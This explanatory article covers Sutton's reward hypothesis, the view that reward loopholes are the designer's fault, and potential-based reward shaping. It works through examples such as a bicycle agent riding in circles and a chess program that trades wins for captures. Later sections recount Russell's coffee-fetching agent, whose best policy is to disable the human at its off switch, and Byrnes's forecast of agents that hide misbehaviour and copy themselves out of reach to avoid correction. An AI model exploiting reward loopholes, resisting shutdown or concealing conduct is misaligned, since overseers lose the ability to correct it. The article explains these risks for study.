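# The reward hypothesis and the view that reward loopholes are the designer's error

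## What the reward hypothesis says and how it divides the work

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns how to behave by trial and error. Nobody shows it the right action. Its only guide to how well it is doing is a number called the reward, which it receives after acting, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring in more. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, contrasted this with older control engineering in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the psychologist Stephen José Hanson. A controller such as a thermostat drives an error to zero, and its maker specifies what it should do, whereas a reward maximiser has to discover what to do.

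The reward hypothesis is Sutton's claim that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. Agents sometimes earn high reward by behaving in ways nobody wanted, and researchers disagree about whether the fault lies with the person who wrote the reward, the idea that one number can express a goal, or the learning process. Although the hypothesis is not itself about blame, it bears on this disagreement because it comes with a view of who is responsible for which part of the work.

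### The can-collecting robot

An example from the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (first edition 1998), helps explain the basic terms. A mobile robot collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery.

The agent is the program that decides how to find cans, based on the battery's charge. Everything else is the environment, including the office, the cans, and the robot's own battery, arm and gripper. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, which in this toy version has only two values, battery high or battery low. It then picks an action, which can be searching for cans, waiting for somebody to bring one or, when the battery is low, returning to base to recharge. One step later the environment returns a new state and a reward. Each can gives a reward of +1. If the battery goes flat during a search, somebody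 has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3, and the robot starts again with a high battery. Theorists call this a Markov reward because it depends only on what happened in the current step.

The textbook leaves the remaining quantities as symbols, but with invented numbers we can solve the whole problem by hand. Suppose a completed search brings in two cans on average and a step of waiting brings in one. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it low half the time. A search that starts on a low battery runs it flat half the time, and the robot then collects nothing.

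| Battery | Action | Average reward | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | 2 | High or low, evenly |
| High | Wait | 1 | High |
| Low | Search | −0.5 (either 2 or −3, evenly) | Low, or high after a rescue, evenly |
| Low | Wait | 1 | Low |
| Low | Recharge | 0 | High |

An agent that looked only at the next reward would never recharge, since recharging earns nothing. What it has to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time. A robot that works for ever could pile up an infinite sum, so the usual definition discounts later rewards:

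G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and so on. The discount rate γ (gamma) is at least 0 and, in this endless case, less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a can collected on the next step counts as 1, a can collected one step later counts as 0.9, and a can collected ten steps after the first counts as about 0.35. Collecting one can on every step forever adds up to 10. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

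A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, such as "search when high, recharge when low". An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, whatever state the agent starts from, and every finite problem of this kind has at least one. To find it, write v(high) and v(low) for the best expected return obtainable from each level of charge. Each must equal the worth of the best action available there, counting both the reward on the next step and the discounted value of wherever the robot ends up:

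v(high) = the larger of
- search: 2 + 0.9 × [½ v(high) + ½ v(low)]
- wait: 1 + 0.9 × v(high)

v(low) = the largest of
- search: −0.5 + 0.9 × [½ v(high) + ½ v(low)]
- wait: 1 + 0.9 × v(low)
- recharge: 0.9 × v(high)

These are the Bellman optimality equations, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Their solution here is v(high) ≈ 13.8 and v(low) ≈ 12.4. The office robot achieves these values by searching when its battery is high and recharging when it is low, which is sensible behaviour.

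If we set the penalty for a rescue to zero and keep the office, the solution method and the rest of the reward the same, the solution becomes v(high) = 15.5 and v(low) = 14.5. The best action on a low battery is then to keep searching, because a rescue recharges the robot without a penalty. The robot will run out of power on half of its low-battery searches, and someone will have to fetch it each time. With these numbers, the best action on a low battery changes at a penalty of about 0.76, or three quarters of a can.

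Real learning algorithms can rarely solve such equations. They usually start without the probabilities and have to estimate from experience which actions bring reward, and most problems of interest are far too big to solve exactly. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ states, and solving its equations exactly would take thousands of years by the textbook's estimate. Agents therefore use approximations, so the optimal policy is more often a standard for judging a learner than a policy the learner reaches.

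### The claim and where it came from

The reward hypothesis, in Sutton's words, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...", called the reward.

Nearly every word of the hypothesis adds an assumption. "Scalar" means a single number, so a robot that should collect cans and also avoid bumping into people needs a rate of exchange between cans and bumps. "Cumulative sum" means that rewards received at different times are added together. "Expected value" means that an even chance of two cans is worth exactly as much as one can for certain. "Received" means that the number comes from outside the part of the system that makes the decisions. "Well thought of" is the loosest phrase. It requires only that treating a goal this way loses nothing that matters, so a creature with a goal need not have such a number anywhere inside it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling,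 Martin and colleagues, 2023) makes the phrase precise by taking it to mean that for any goal there is a reward that ranks policies in the same order as the goal does.

The practical argument for the claim is that defining goals through rewards has worked on a wide range of tasks. To teach a robot to walk, researchers have rewarded it at each time step in proportion to its forward motion. In a maze, the reward is often −1 for every time step before the exit, so a faster escape gets a higher total. In chess, the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

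Sources differ somewhat on who first made the claim. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report on a conference session with Sutton, attributes it to Sutton in 2004. The slides of McGill University's *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) trace the wording to a page on Sutton's website and a recorded 2017 lecture by the computer scientist Michael Littman. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021), which Littman co-wrote, calls it "Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis". A 2018 draft of the textbook's second edition, which prints the hypothesis in full, credits Littman with suggesting it in a personal communication. Most later writers still call it Sutton's.

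The thinking behind the reward hypothesis is older than 2004. Sutton had been arguing along these lines since at least the 1980s, as Hanson reminded him, and he traced his interest to the psychology of animal learning. He said that animals obviously learn by reward and penalty, and that he had found it amazing that artificial intelligence once left this out.

Sutton's hypothesis matters to the field because, if it is true, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Bowling and colleagues reach this conclusion by combining the hypothesis with a definition from John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis as one of three assumptions that have shaped the field, along with a focus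 on modelling environments rather than agents and a view of learning as finding the solution to a task. The hypothesis is contested. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* offers mathematical counterexamples, while Bowling and colleagues work out the conditions under which it holds.

### A different claim with a similar name

In 2021 Sutton co-authored a second hypothesis that is easily confused with the first. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Its examples are a squirrel and a kitchen robot. To do well at getting food, a squirrel has to recognise nuts, store them and remember where they are. On this view, those abilities need no separate explanation because each helps the squirrel get reward.

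A 2025 lecture at McGill University presents the paper as a thought experiment. Researchers have tended to give each ability its own objective, such as object recognition for perception and next-word prediction for language. This has brought great progress on separate abilities, but combining them has been very difficult. The paper raises the possibility that the pursuit of reward could be the single problem behind them all.

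The 2021 claim concerns how intelligence arises, while the earlier one concerns how to express a goal, so only the earlier one bears on what a designer can be expected to write down. Someone could accept either without the other. They could believe that every goal has a matching reward, but that learning from reward alone would never produce an intelligent machine in any reasonable time. Or they could believe that the pursuit of food made squirrels clever, but that some human purposes cannot be expressed as a single number. Sutton also limited the later claim. When Hanson objected that the paper left out how an agent builds models of the world, Sutton answered that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution".

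### Where the agent stops

If reward defines the problem, someone or something other than the learner must supply it. Sutton and Barto's textbook rule for separating agent from environment reflects this. They assign to the environment anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily, including a robot's motors and sensors and an animal's muscles. They also place the computation of reward outside the agent, even in animals, whose bodies presumably perform it internally. They do so because this computation defines the task, and an agent that could change it at will would no longer have a task.

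The line marks the limit of what the agent controls, not what it knows. An agent may know exactly how its actions produce reward and still find the problem hard, just as a person may understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. The rule is also a convention for stating problems, which the hardware may or may not enforce, and an agent that finds a way to alter its own reward is acting outside that convention.

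That line divides the work between a designer and an algorithm. The designer, the person or team that sets up the learning problem, chooses the reward and the environment. The algorithm looks for a policy with the highest expected return. In a thought experiment by Abel, Precup and colleagues, Alice is the designer and Bob is the learning agent. Bowling and colleagues make a related distinction. In the simplest version of the theory, the agent doing the maximising is also the one whose preferences count, but in practice the preferences often belong to a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue them.

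Bob can check his work mathematically by comparing the expected returns of different policies, but Alice has no such test because the equations contain only the reward she wrote, not the goal she intended. In the can-collecting example, the equations are equally well formed with a rescue penalty of zero or 3, and a solver could handle both. The reward hypothesis doesn't help her choose between them, because it is only a claim that a suitable reward exists and includes no method for finding it.

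A loophole is a way to earn high reward without achieving the intended goal. Researchers call using one an exploit, reward hacking or specification gaming. If Alice wanted a robot that gathers cans and looks after itself, letting its battery run flat to get recharged is a loophole in the version without a penalty. Under the division of work just described, Bob has done his part correctly when he uses the loophole, because his part was to maximise the reward as written. If the hypothesis is true, Alice could have written a reward without the loophole.

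## The view that a loophole is the designer's error

From the claim that Alice could have written a reward without the loophole, it is a short step to the claim that the loophole is her mistake. People who hold the designer's-error view take that step. They place the fault in the reward or the environment as the designer specified it, and not in the learning algorithm. Their reasoning runs as follows:

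1. An optimal policy is, by definition, one with the highest expected return under the reward as written.
2. So an algorithm that finds an optimal policy has made no mistake, however odd the policy looks.
3. For every goal there is some reward whose optimal policies achieve it.
4. So if the optimal policy does not achieve the goal, the designer chose the wrong reward when a right one existed.

Nobody disputes the definition, and the judgment about the algorithm follows from how Alice and Bob divide the work. The conclusion that a loophole is the designer's error depends on the reward hypothesis, the claim that a right reward always exists. If that claim were false, a bad result might only show that no reward could have expressed the goal, and Alice could hardly be at fault for not writing one.

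The view is also practical, because an engineer who accepts it knows where to make the repair. With the office robot, a large enough rescue penalty fixes the problem without any change to the solver. Weakening the algorithm instead could mean losing good solutions that nobody had thought of, since the same search finds both those and the loopholes. In the second edition of their textbook (2018), Sutton and Barto remark that anyone with experience of reinforcement learning has probably seen a system discover unexpected ways to get a lot of reward, and that some of these are welcome. An agent that finds a loophole has also shown skill by the standard Sutton gave AIhub, where he said that a general ability to maximise reward is intelligence "almost by definition".

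### Winning at chess and taking pieces

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, not for subgoals such as capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board. A program rewarded for captures might find a way to take pieces even if that meant losing the game. Their general rule is that an agent's reward should express "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved".

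Suppose a chess program earns +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and an extra c for each capture. Chess games end, so we can add up the rewards without discounting. A quick win with three captures earns 1 + 3c. A loss in which the program captures all 15 of the opponent's pieces other than the king earns −1 + 15c. The loss earns more than the win when 12c is greater than 2, that is, when c is greater than 1/6.

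| Reward per capture | Win with 3 captures | Loss with 15 captures | Game with the higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | The win |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | The win |
| 1/6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Neither |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2 | The loss |

(Strictly, a lone king cannot give checkmate, so the program would have to resign to lose that game. If it makes 14 captures and leaves the opponent one piece to mate with, the threshold is 2/11, or about 0.18.)

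The algorithm stays the same when the reward passes 1/6. If these are the only two games available, a program is correct to pick the win when the reward is 0.1 and the loss when it is 0.2, because whoever set the reward at 0.2 made losing the better result.

Smaller capture rewards also do damage. Suppose the program has taken three pieces and can give checkmate at once, for a total of 1 + 3c. It could instead take five more pieces, then lose with probability q and win otherwise. Playing on earns 1 − 2q + 8c on average, so it is the better choice when q is less than 2.5c. At c = 0.1, well below the threshold in the table, the optimal policy accepts up to a one-in-four chance of losing a game it could have won immediately.

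Designers add such rewards for a reason. A beginner at chess almost never wins, so a program that earns reward only for winning may play for a very long time with nothing to learn from. Sutton and Barto suggest putting the chess knowledge somewhere else, in the program's starting estimate of how promising each position is. A first guess that an extra queen is good may speed up learning, though they warn that it will not always do so. Experience can then correct the guess, because the program keeps comparing its estimates with the rewards it actually gets. Experience cannot correct the reward in the same way. (Later theory on shaping rewards identified extra rewards that leave the optimal policy alone.)

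Chess is also a favorable example for the designer's-error view, because its rules already determine who has won. Sutton and Barto say such goals are easy to turn into rewards, and they give a household robot assistant as a hard case. The chess example shows that a well-meant addition can spoil a good reward, but it gives no reason to think that the owner of a household robot has a good reward to start from.

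### Finding the right reward

The argument has a gap, because a right reward can exist without the designer being able to find it. Every lottery draw has a winning number, but nobody blames a ticket buyer for failing to pick it.

Part of the trouble is that "error" can mean either a mismatch between the reward and the goal or a lapse that a competent person would have avoided. The four steps establish a mismatch. To show that Alice was also careless or incompetent, people who hold the view need a reason to think a good designer would have found the right reward.

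Their best reason is that designers can correct a reward by trial and error. Sutton and Barto describe it as common practice for the designer to adjust the reward and try again if the agent learns the wrong thing. The designer judges each attempt by the criteria the reward is meant to capture. This can work because bad behaviour is often easier to recognise than to rule out in advance. Alice may never have thought about flat batteries, but after fetching the robot from down the corridor three times, she will add a penalty for them. To do this, she has to see the behaviour and still be able to change the reward afterwards. Later disputes over the designer's-error view are largely about whether designers can count on meeting these two conditions.

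A further complication in the same textbook is that an agent with limited computing power, information or time to learn may get closer to the designer's goal if it is rewarded for something else. Sutton and Barto give the example of animals, which cannot directly assess the nutritional value of most foods but evolved to find certain tastes rewarding. This reward works fairly well in the environments where it evolved. They also cite 2009 experiments by Singh, Lewis and Barto in which an agent's success depended in subtle ways on details of its reward, and intuition was not always enough to find a good one.

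This is in tension with the advice to reward only winning. The designer still chooses the reward, but the choice now depends on the weaknesses of a particular learner as well as on the goal. Alice could therefore state her goal perfectly and still pick the wrong reward for her robot.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The idea that a machine's bad behaviour is its maker's mistake is older than the reward hypothesis. In 1952 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that the dangers of the machine were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The computer scientist Arthur Samuel quoted the line in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), his comments on Wiener's paper, as a sign that Wiener had been complacent at the time. Samuel attributed this partly to a belief that computers would always be severely limited, and added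 that Wiener could not have foreseen how much they would improve.

By the end of the decade Wiener was less calm. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People found this belief comforting because it seemed to mean that a machine would always remain under its maker's control. Wiener pointed to machines that played checkers (draughts) and adjusted their strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of work, they could beat the person who had programmed them. He granted that people might in principle understand everything such a machine does, but said it might work so fast that they would understand it only after the damage was done.

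Researchers would now call several of Wiener's examples loopholes. A bottle factory run for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. A machine that learns to fight from a war game may win on points in a way that destroys the country, if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants. Wiener also retold "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. He concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interfere with once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

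Wiener, like holders of the designer's-error view, put the responsibility on the people who set the purpose. He demanded certainty in advance because he thought correction might come too late.

Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered in *Science* that September (abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are those its programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also specified.

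The remark about subsidiary intentions is the strongest part of the reply, because it accounts for unexpected behaviour. Nobody tells a chess program to throw away won games, but the behaviour follows from the reward for captures and the learning rule, both of which people chose. This correctly explains where the behaviour comes from, but it does not answer Wiener's point. "The programmer's intentions" can mean what the programmer specified or what the programmer wanted, and the war machine is dangerous because the two differ.

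Samuel still disagreed with Wiener in his 1981 comments, where he accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified, given how much good computers had done. Two decades of useful computers count against a general fear of automation, but they are weaker evidence about Wiener's subject in 1960, which was learning machines that nobody can stop in time.

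The field's textbook, by Sutton and Barto, is closer to Wiener on this point. In the closing section, they quote Wiener's later retelling of "The Monkey's Paw" and add Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and causes a flood. They write that the difficulty of choosing an objective is old and that reinforcement learning shares it with every method based on optimisation. A designer who specifies a wish only indirectly, through a reward, will not know how closely the agent will fulfil it until learning is complete. What the agent learns may violate considerations the designer never thought about.

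Sutton and Barto point out that engineers and architects have used optimisation for hundreds of years, with much benefit. They have also found ways to limit its risks, such as imposing constraints, pursuing several objectives at once or restricting the search to cautious policies. Researchers have adapted some of these methods to reinforcement learning, but Sutton and Barto say that making sure an agent's goal matches our own "remains a challenge". They agree with the designer's-error view that the problem lies in the reward, but they do not treat it as carelessness. They also call careful reward design essential in the situation that worried Wiener, where an agent acts in the real world and people cannot vet its actions or easily interrupt it.

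### LeCun and Russell on stupid objectives

A blunter version of the view appeared in a 2019 argument on Facebook, transcribed as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued in an article that intelligent machines would have no drive to dominate people unless somebody built one in.

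Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading textbook on artificial intelligence, replied with a toy problem. An agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby may switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the agent off one time in a hundred, leaving the human alone earns 0.99 on average and pressing the button earns 1. The advantage shrinks as the risk falls but remains as long as there is any risk, so the optimal policy always presses the button. Russell stressed that the agent would do this without hatred or a survival instinct.

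LeCun did not dispute the mathematics, but he doubted that anyone clever enough to build a super-intelligent machine would give it such a reward. He said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguard terms and "rather incompetent" not to have a way of adding more later. In the toy problem, any penalty above 0.01 for pressing the button would be enough. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but no reason to expect anyone to leave out the brakes.

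Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook must have stopped because the objective was wrong. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of people correcting bad side effects after they emerged.

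The Facebook case partly supports each position. Its engineers were presumably neither stupid nor incompetent, yet they gave a system with billions of users an objective that the company later abandoned, so LeCun's opening claim was too strong. However, the company was able to change the objective.

LeCun's own position also shifted during the exchange. He agreed that designing good objectives is hard, and he wrote that objectives must be open to revision because nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives. If so, failing to predict one consequence is not a sign of incompetence, and a designer can be blamed only for failing to notice the problem and fix it. LeCun expected this to be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, while parents and lawmakers can influence people only indirectly.

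LeCun identified the remaining, narrower disagreement as how likely it is that someone will accidentally build a very powerful system with a bad objective that nobody can modify. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Bengio worried that smarter agents exploit a flawed objective more easily and that their mistakes do more harm, which leaves less time to react. Russell's toy problem adds to this worry, because an agent that gets more reward by disabling the person at the off switch may also get more, under its present reward function, by disabling the person who is about to rewrite that function.

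### Letting users correct the reward

In 2025 Sutton and David Silver, the lead author of *Reward is enough*, proposed a way to build correction into the system. Their chapter "Welcome to the Era of Experience" predicts that powerful agents will learn mainly from their own experience rather than human data. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes the chapter's passage on where the rewards would come from.

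Silver and Sutton start from measurable quantities, such as heart rate, exam results, profit or energy consumption. An agent rewarded for only one of these would not be a general-purpose assistant, so a neural network would combine them into a reward to suit each user. If a user wants to get fit, the network might compute the reward from heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam scores. The agent then learns to maximise that reward. Meanwhile, users report how satisfied they are, and the network is adjusted to correct any mismatch between the reward and what they want.

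This directly addresses the gap in the designer's-error argument, because the system keeps searching for the right reward and nobody has to find it at the start. In effect, it automates the old practice of adjusting the reward and trying again, with the user in the designer's place. The original difficulty remains at a higher level, because user satisfaction is now the measure of success, and an agent may be able to raise reported satisfaction without doing what the user wanted.

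Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on agents of this type, expects the plan to fail. He first considers the fitness example without user feedback. An agent rewarded for the steps a wearable tracker records could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also drug the user to increase their sleep, or force them to exercise endlessly. These are thought experiments, and Silver and Sutton could easily reply that the user would complain about the paint shaker and the reward would change.

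Byrnes's main objection is to that reply. He describes a "usual debugging loop" in which developers train an agent, switch it off if they dislike what it does, change the reward or the environment, and train again. He calls this a great approach for today's systems and expects it to keep working for some time. But he argues that it breaks down once an agent can plan well enough to treat its developers as an obstacle. Such an agent would do better to hide any misbehaviour that would lead them to edit it or switch it off, at least until it has copied itself somewhere they cannot reach, and by then it is too late to correct the reward.

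Byrnes is making a forecast and offers no experiment in which the loop fails like this. But his argument relies on the same calculation as Russell's coffee problem, with a more capable agent and a less obvious off switch. Silver and Sutton's feedback scheme answers the argument only if users can still see what the agent is doing and the agent cannot block the change to its reward.

Byrnes adds that he has no good plan for such agents and believes that nobody else does either. If he is right, a designer who gives one of them an unsafe reward would be at fault for building the agent before anyone knew what reward to give it, rather than for overlooking a known answer.

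## How some loopholes became rules for writing rewards

On the designer's-error view, the designer should correct the reward and move on. The view also led to a more lasting result in the late 1990s, when three researchers studied a kind of loophole that designers kept creating by accident. They worked out what the faulty rewards had in common and proved a theorem about what a designer can safely add to a reward.

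These loopholes came from shaping, a technique that reinforcement learning borrowed from behavioural psychology. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, explains it with a dog that has to fetch slippers. The dog will probably never do this by chance, so a trainer who rewards only the finished job may never give a reward. The trainer therefore rewards the dog for going into the closet, later for going near the slippers, and later still for picking them up. Designers have the same trouble with learning programs, such as the chess beginner in the previous section, so they often add a shaping reward for progress. But a dog trainer watches the dog and stops giving treats for the closet once it has learned that part. Parr doubts that such constant adjustment is practical with robots. If the shaping reward stays in place, an agent may get more reward by collecting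 it repeatedly than by finishing the job.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Jette Randløv, a doctoral student at the Niels Bohr Institute in Denmark, worked with Preben Alstrøm on an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing part of the work. At each time step the agent received the angle, speed and acceleration of the bicycle's lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over.

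In one run, none of the first 151 attempts got further than seven metres. But on average, agents fell only about 500 times before they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds, at which point the researchers stopped the training. Randløv pointed out that the person training an agent like this doesn't need to know the right action in any situation and only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid.

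That was easy for balancing. The harder task in Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, was to stay upright while riding to a particular place 1,000 metres away. They used the Sarsa(λ) algorithm, which estimates the return that will follow each action in each state. After every step, Sarsa adds the reward it received to the discounted estimate for the next action it has chosen, then moves its estimate for the action it just took part of the way towards that sum. (The name lists the data used in each update, which are state, action, reward, state, action.) The λ (lambda) controls how much of each correction Sarsa also passes back to earlier actions. This matters on a bicycle because the mistake that causes a fall may have come some time before it.

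A rider that has only just learned to balance is unlikely to reach a distant goal by luck, so Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent extra reward for driving towards it. In their first experiments the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their explanation that the circling "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", because they had rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but had not punished it for driving away.

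This is the designer's-error view applied to a real case. Randløv and Alstrøm found nothing wrong with Sarsa, which had discovered that half of every circle paid and the other half was free. Their explanation also points to the repair, which is to make driving away cost something. They report that they did solve the combined problem, using one neural network to balance and another to steer. (The bicycle's tracks later became the basis for the cover of the second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook.)

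A made-up example shows how strong the incentive to ride in circles can be. Suppose each lap takes the rider through distances of 10, 9, 8, 9 and 10 from the goal, and each step closer earns +1 while each step away earns nothing. Each lap then earns 2. If reaching the goal earns 100 and there is no discounting, 50 laps earn as much as reaching the goal, and the rider can still go there afterwards. A larger reward for the goal only increases the number of laps needed to match it.

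### Soccer, and why rescaling is a poor fix

The other standard example is a robot soccer player. The natural choice is to reward goals, but a beginner seldom scores, so the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. In Parr's retelling, the agent "vibrates", touching the ball over and over without ever trying to score. It does this because each touch earns a reward and there is no penalty for moving away briefly to touch the ball again.

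Parr calls it tricky in practice to fix such a loophole by making the extra reward smaller or the real one bigger. With discounting this can work, but the threshold is hard to guess. Suppose the rider is one step from the goal and can turn round at will, with a discount rate of 0.99. The rider earns 1 plus the prize by finishing, or about 49.8 by backing off and approaching again forever. Never arriving is therefore optimal if the prize is below about 48.8, even though the bonus for a single step is only 1. The threshold also depends on the discount rate, so a designer who changes the rate for an unrelated reason can bring the loophole back.

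Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a repair that needs no such balancing. Their abstract refers to well-known "bugs" (their quotation marks) in shaping. The word classes the behaviour as a programmer's mistake, but in this case researchers studied it anyway.

### A bonus that cancels itself out

The cyclist and the soccer player could both return to where they had been and keep the reward they had collected on the way. Ng and colleagues' solution makes the agent pay it back. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential (Φ is the Greek letter phi). Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape laid over the states. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in height:

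F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the cyclist, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so that the ground rises as the goal gets nearer. Without discounting (γ = 1), the lap now looks like this:

| Distance from the goal | Reward for approaching only | Change in potential | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 9 | +1 | −10 to −9 | +1 |
| 9 to 8 | +1 | −9 to −8 | +1 |
| 8 to 9 | 0 | −8 to −9 | −1 |
| 9 to 10 | 0 | −9 to −10 | −1 |
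| Whole lap | 2 | | 0 |

The same idea works with discounting, and the proof takes only a few lines. Call the states the agent passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of all the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

When the second bracket is multiplied out, its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the +γΦ(s₁) in the first. The third bracket cancels the second's +γ²Φ(s₂) in the same way, and so on. This is called a telescoping sum. After N steps, only −Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N) remains. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and potentials of limited size, the last term approaches zero and the total is −Φ(s₀).

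The agent can't control that total, because the start state is fixed before it acts. Every policy's expected return from a given start changes by the same amount, so a policy that was best before the addition is still best. Klassen notes that the guarantee also covers near-optimal policies. This is useful because real learners rarely reach the optimum.

Discounting can make a harmless shaping reward look like a loophole. At γ = 0.9, the cyclist's first lap earns about 3.4 in shaping reward. But the discounted total is 10 whether the cyclist circles for ever, stands still at distance 10 (earning 1 per step), or rides straight to the goal. Only the prize for arriving can give the agent a reason to prefer one of these over the others.

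The theorem can also fix the reward for the chess program from the previous section, which gave up winning positions because its designer added c to the reward for each capture. If the potential is c times the number of pieces captured so far and drops to zero when the game ends, each capture still adds c immediately, but the last move subtracts the total. A win with three captures is then worth 1 + 3c − 3c = 1, and a loss with 15 captures is worth −1 + 15c − 15c = −1, so the win is worth more however large c is.

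Although the extra reward always comes to the same total, it helps because it arrives earlier. A program that takes a queen gets an immediate sign that it is doing well, instead of having to wait until the end of the game. The ideal potential for a state is the best return obtainable from it. With that potential, the best action in every state has a shaped reward of zero on average and any worse action has a negative one, so even an agent that looked only one step ahead would choose correctly. A designer who knew those returns would already have solved the problem, but a rough estimate can help.

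Ng and colleagues gave methods for building such estimates from distances and from subgoals. In one test, which Klassen's slides describe, an agent crossed a grid to the opposite corner, losing 1 point per step. It moved in the direction it intended 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was minus a rough estimate of the steps left, calculated by dividing the remaining distance by 0.8. In another test, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. A designer can therefore reward subgoals, provided the reward comes from a potential like these.

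### The conditions on the guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is optimal, as economists already knew from utility theory, and neither does adding a potential-based reward. Any other change may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. In Parr's wording, for every shaping reward that is not potential-based there exists some task in which it changes the optimal policy.

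That is weaker than it may sound, because it does not mean that every other bonus spoils every task. The cyclist's +1 for approaching is not potential-based, yet with a discount rate of 0.99 and a prize of 100 the optimal policy still rides straight to the goal. The designer just needs to know the discount rate and the prize, and how the agent can move, to be sure of it. A potential-based reward is safe without that knowledge. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later worked out the full set of changes that leave the optimal policies alone in each particular task. (The same freedom is a nuisance for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour, since many different rewards fit the same behaviour.)

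For tasks without discounting, the theorem assumes a single final state that every policy is certain to reach and that yields no further reward, and the definition of F does not apply to moves out of that state. Many real tasks can end in several ways, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed how this can bring back a loophole. In his example, an agent can finish at a goal worth 0 or at one worth 100, but the designer has carelessly given the worthless goal a potential of 1,000 and the valuable one a potential of 10. Starting from a state with zero potential, the agent gets 1,000γ for entering the worthless goal and 100 + 10γ for entering the valuable one. It will prefer the worthless goal whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1, and designers almost always use a higher discount rate than that.

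The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) causes the problem. When an episode stops after N steps, this term has not shrunk to zero, and the agent's actions determine which state it stops in. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. A state can keep its usual potential when the agent only passes through it.

The remedy can appear to reward failure. Suppose there is no discounting, and a cyclist starts at distance 10 from the goal and falls over at distance 8. It gets +2 for its progress and then +8 for the fall, because its potential jumps from −8 to 0. The total is 10, the same as for a rider who reaches the goal, and any penalty for falling or prize for arriving is added separately. A designer who sees the +8 in the log might well mistake it for an error and remove it.

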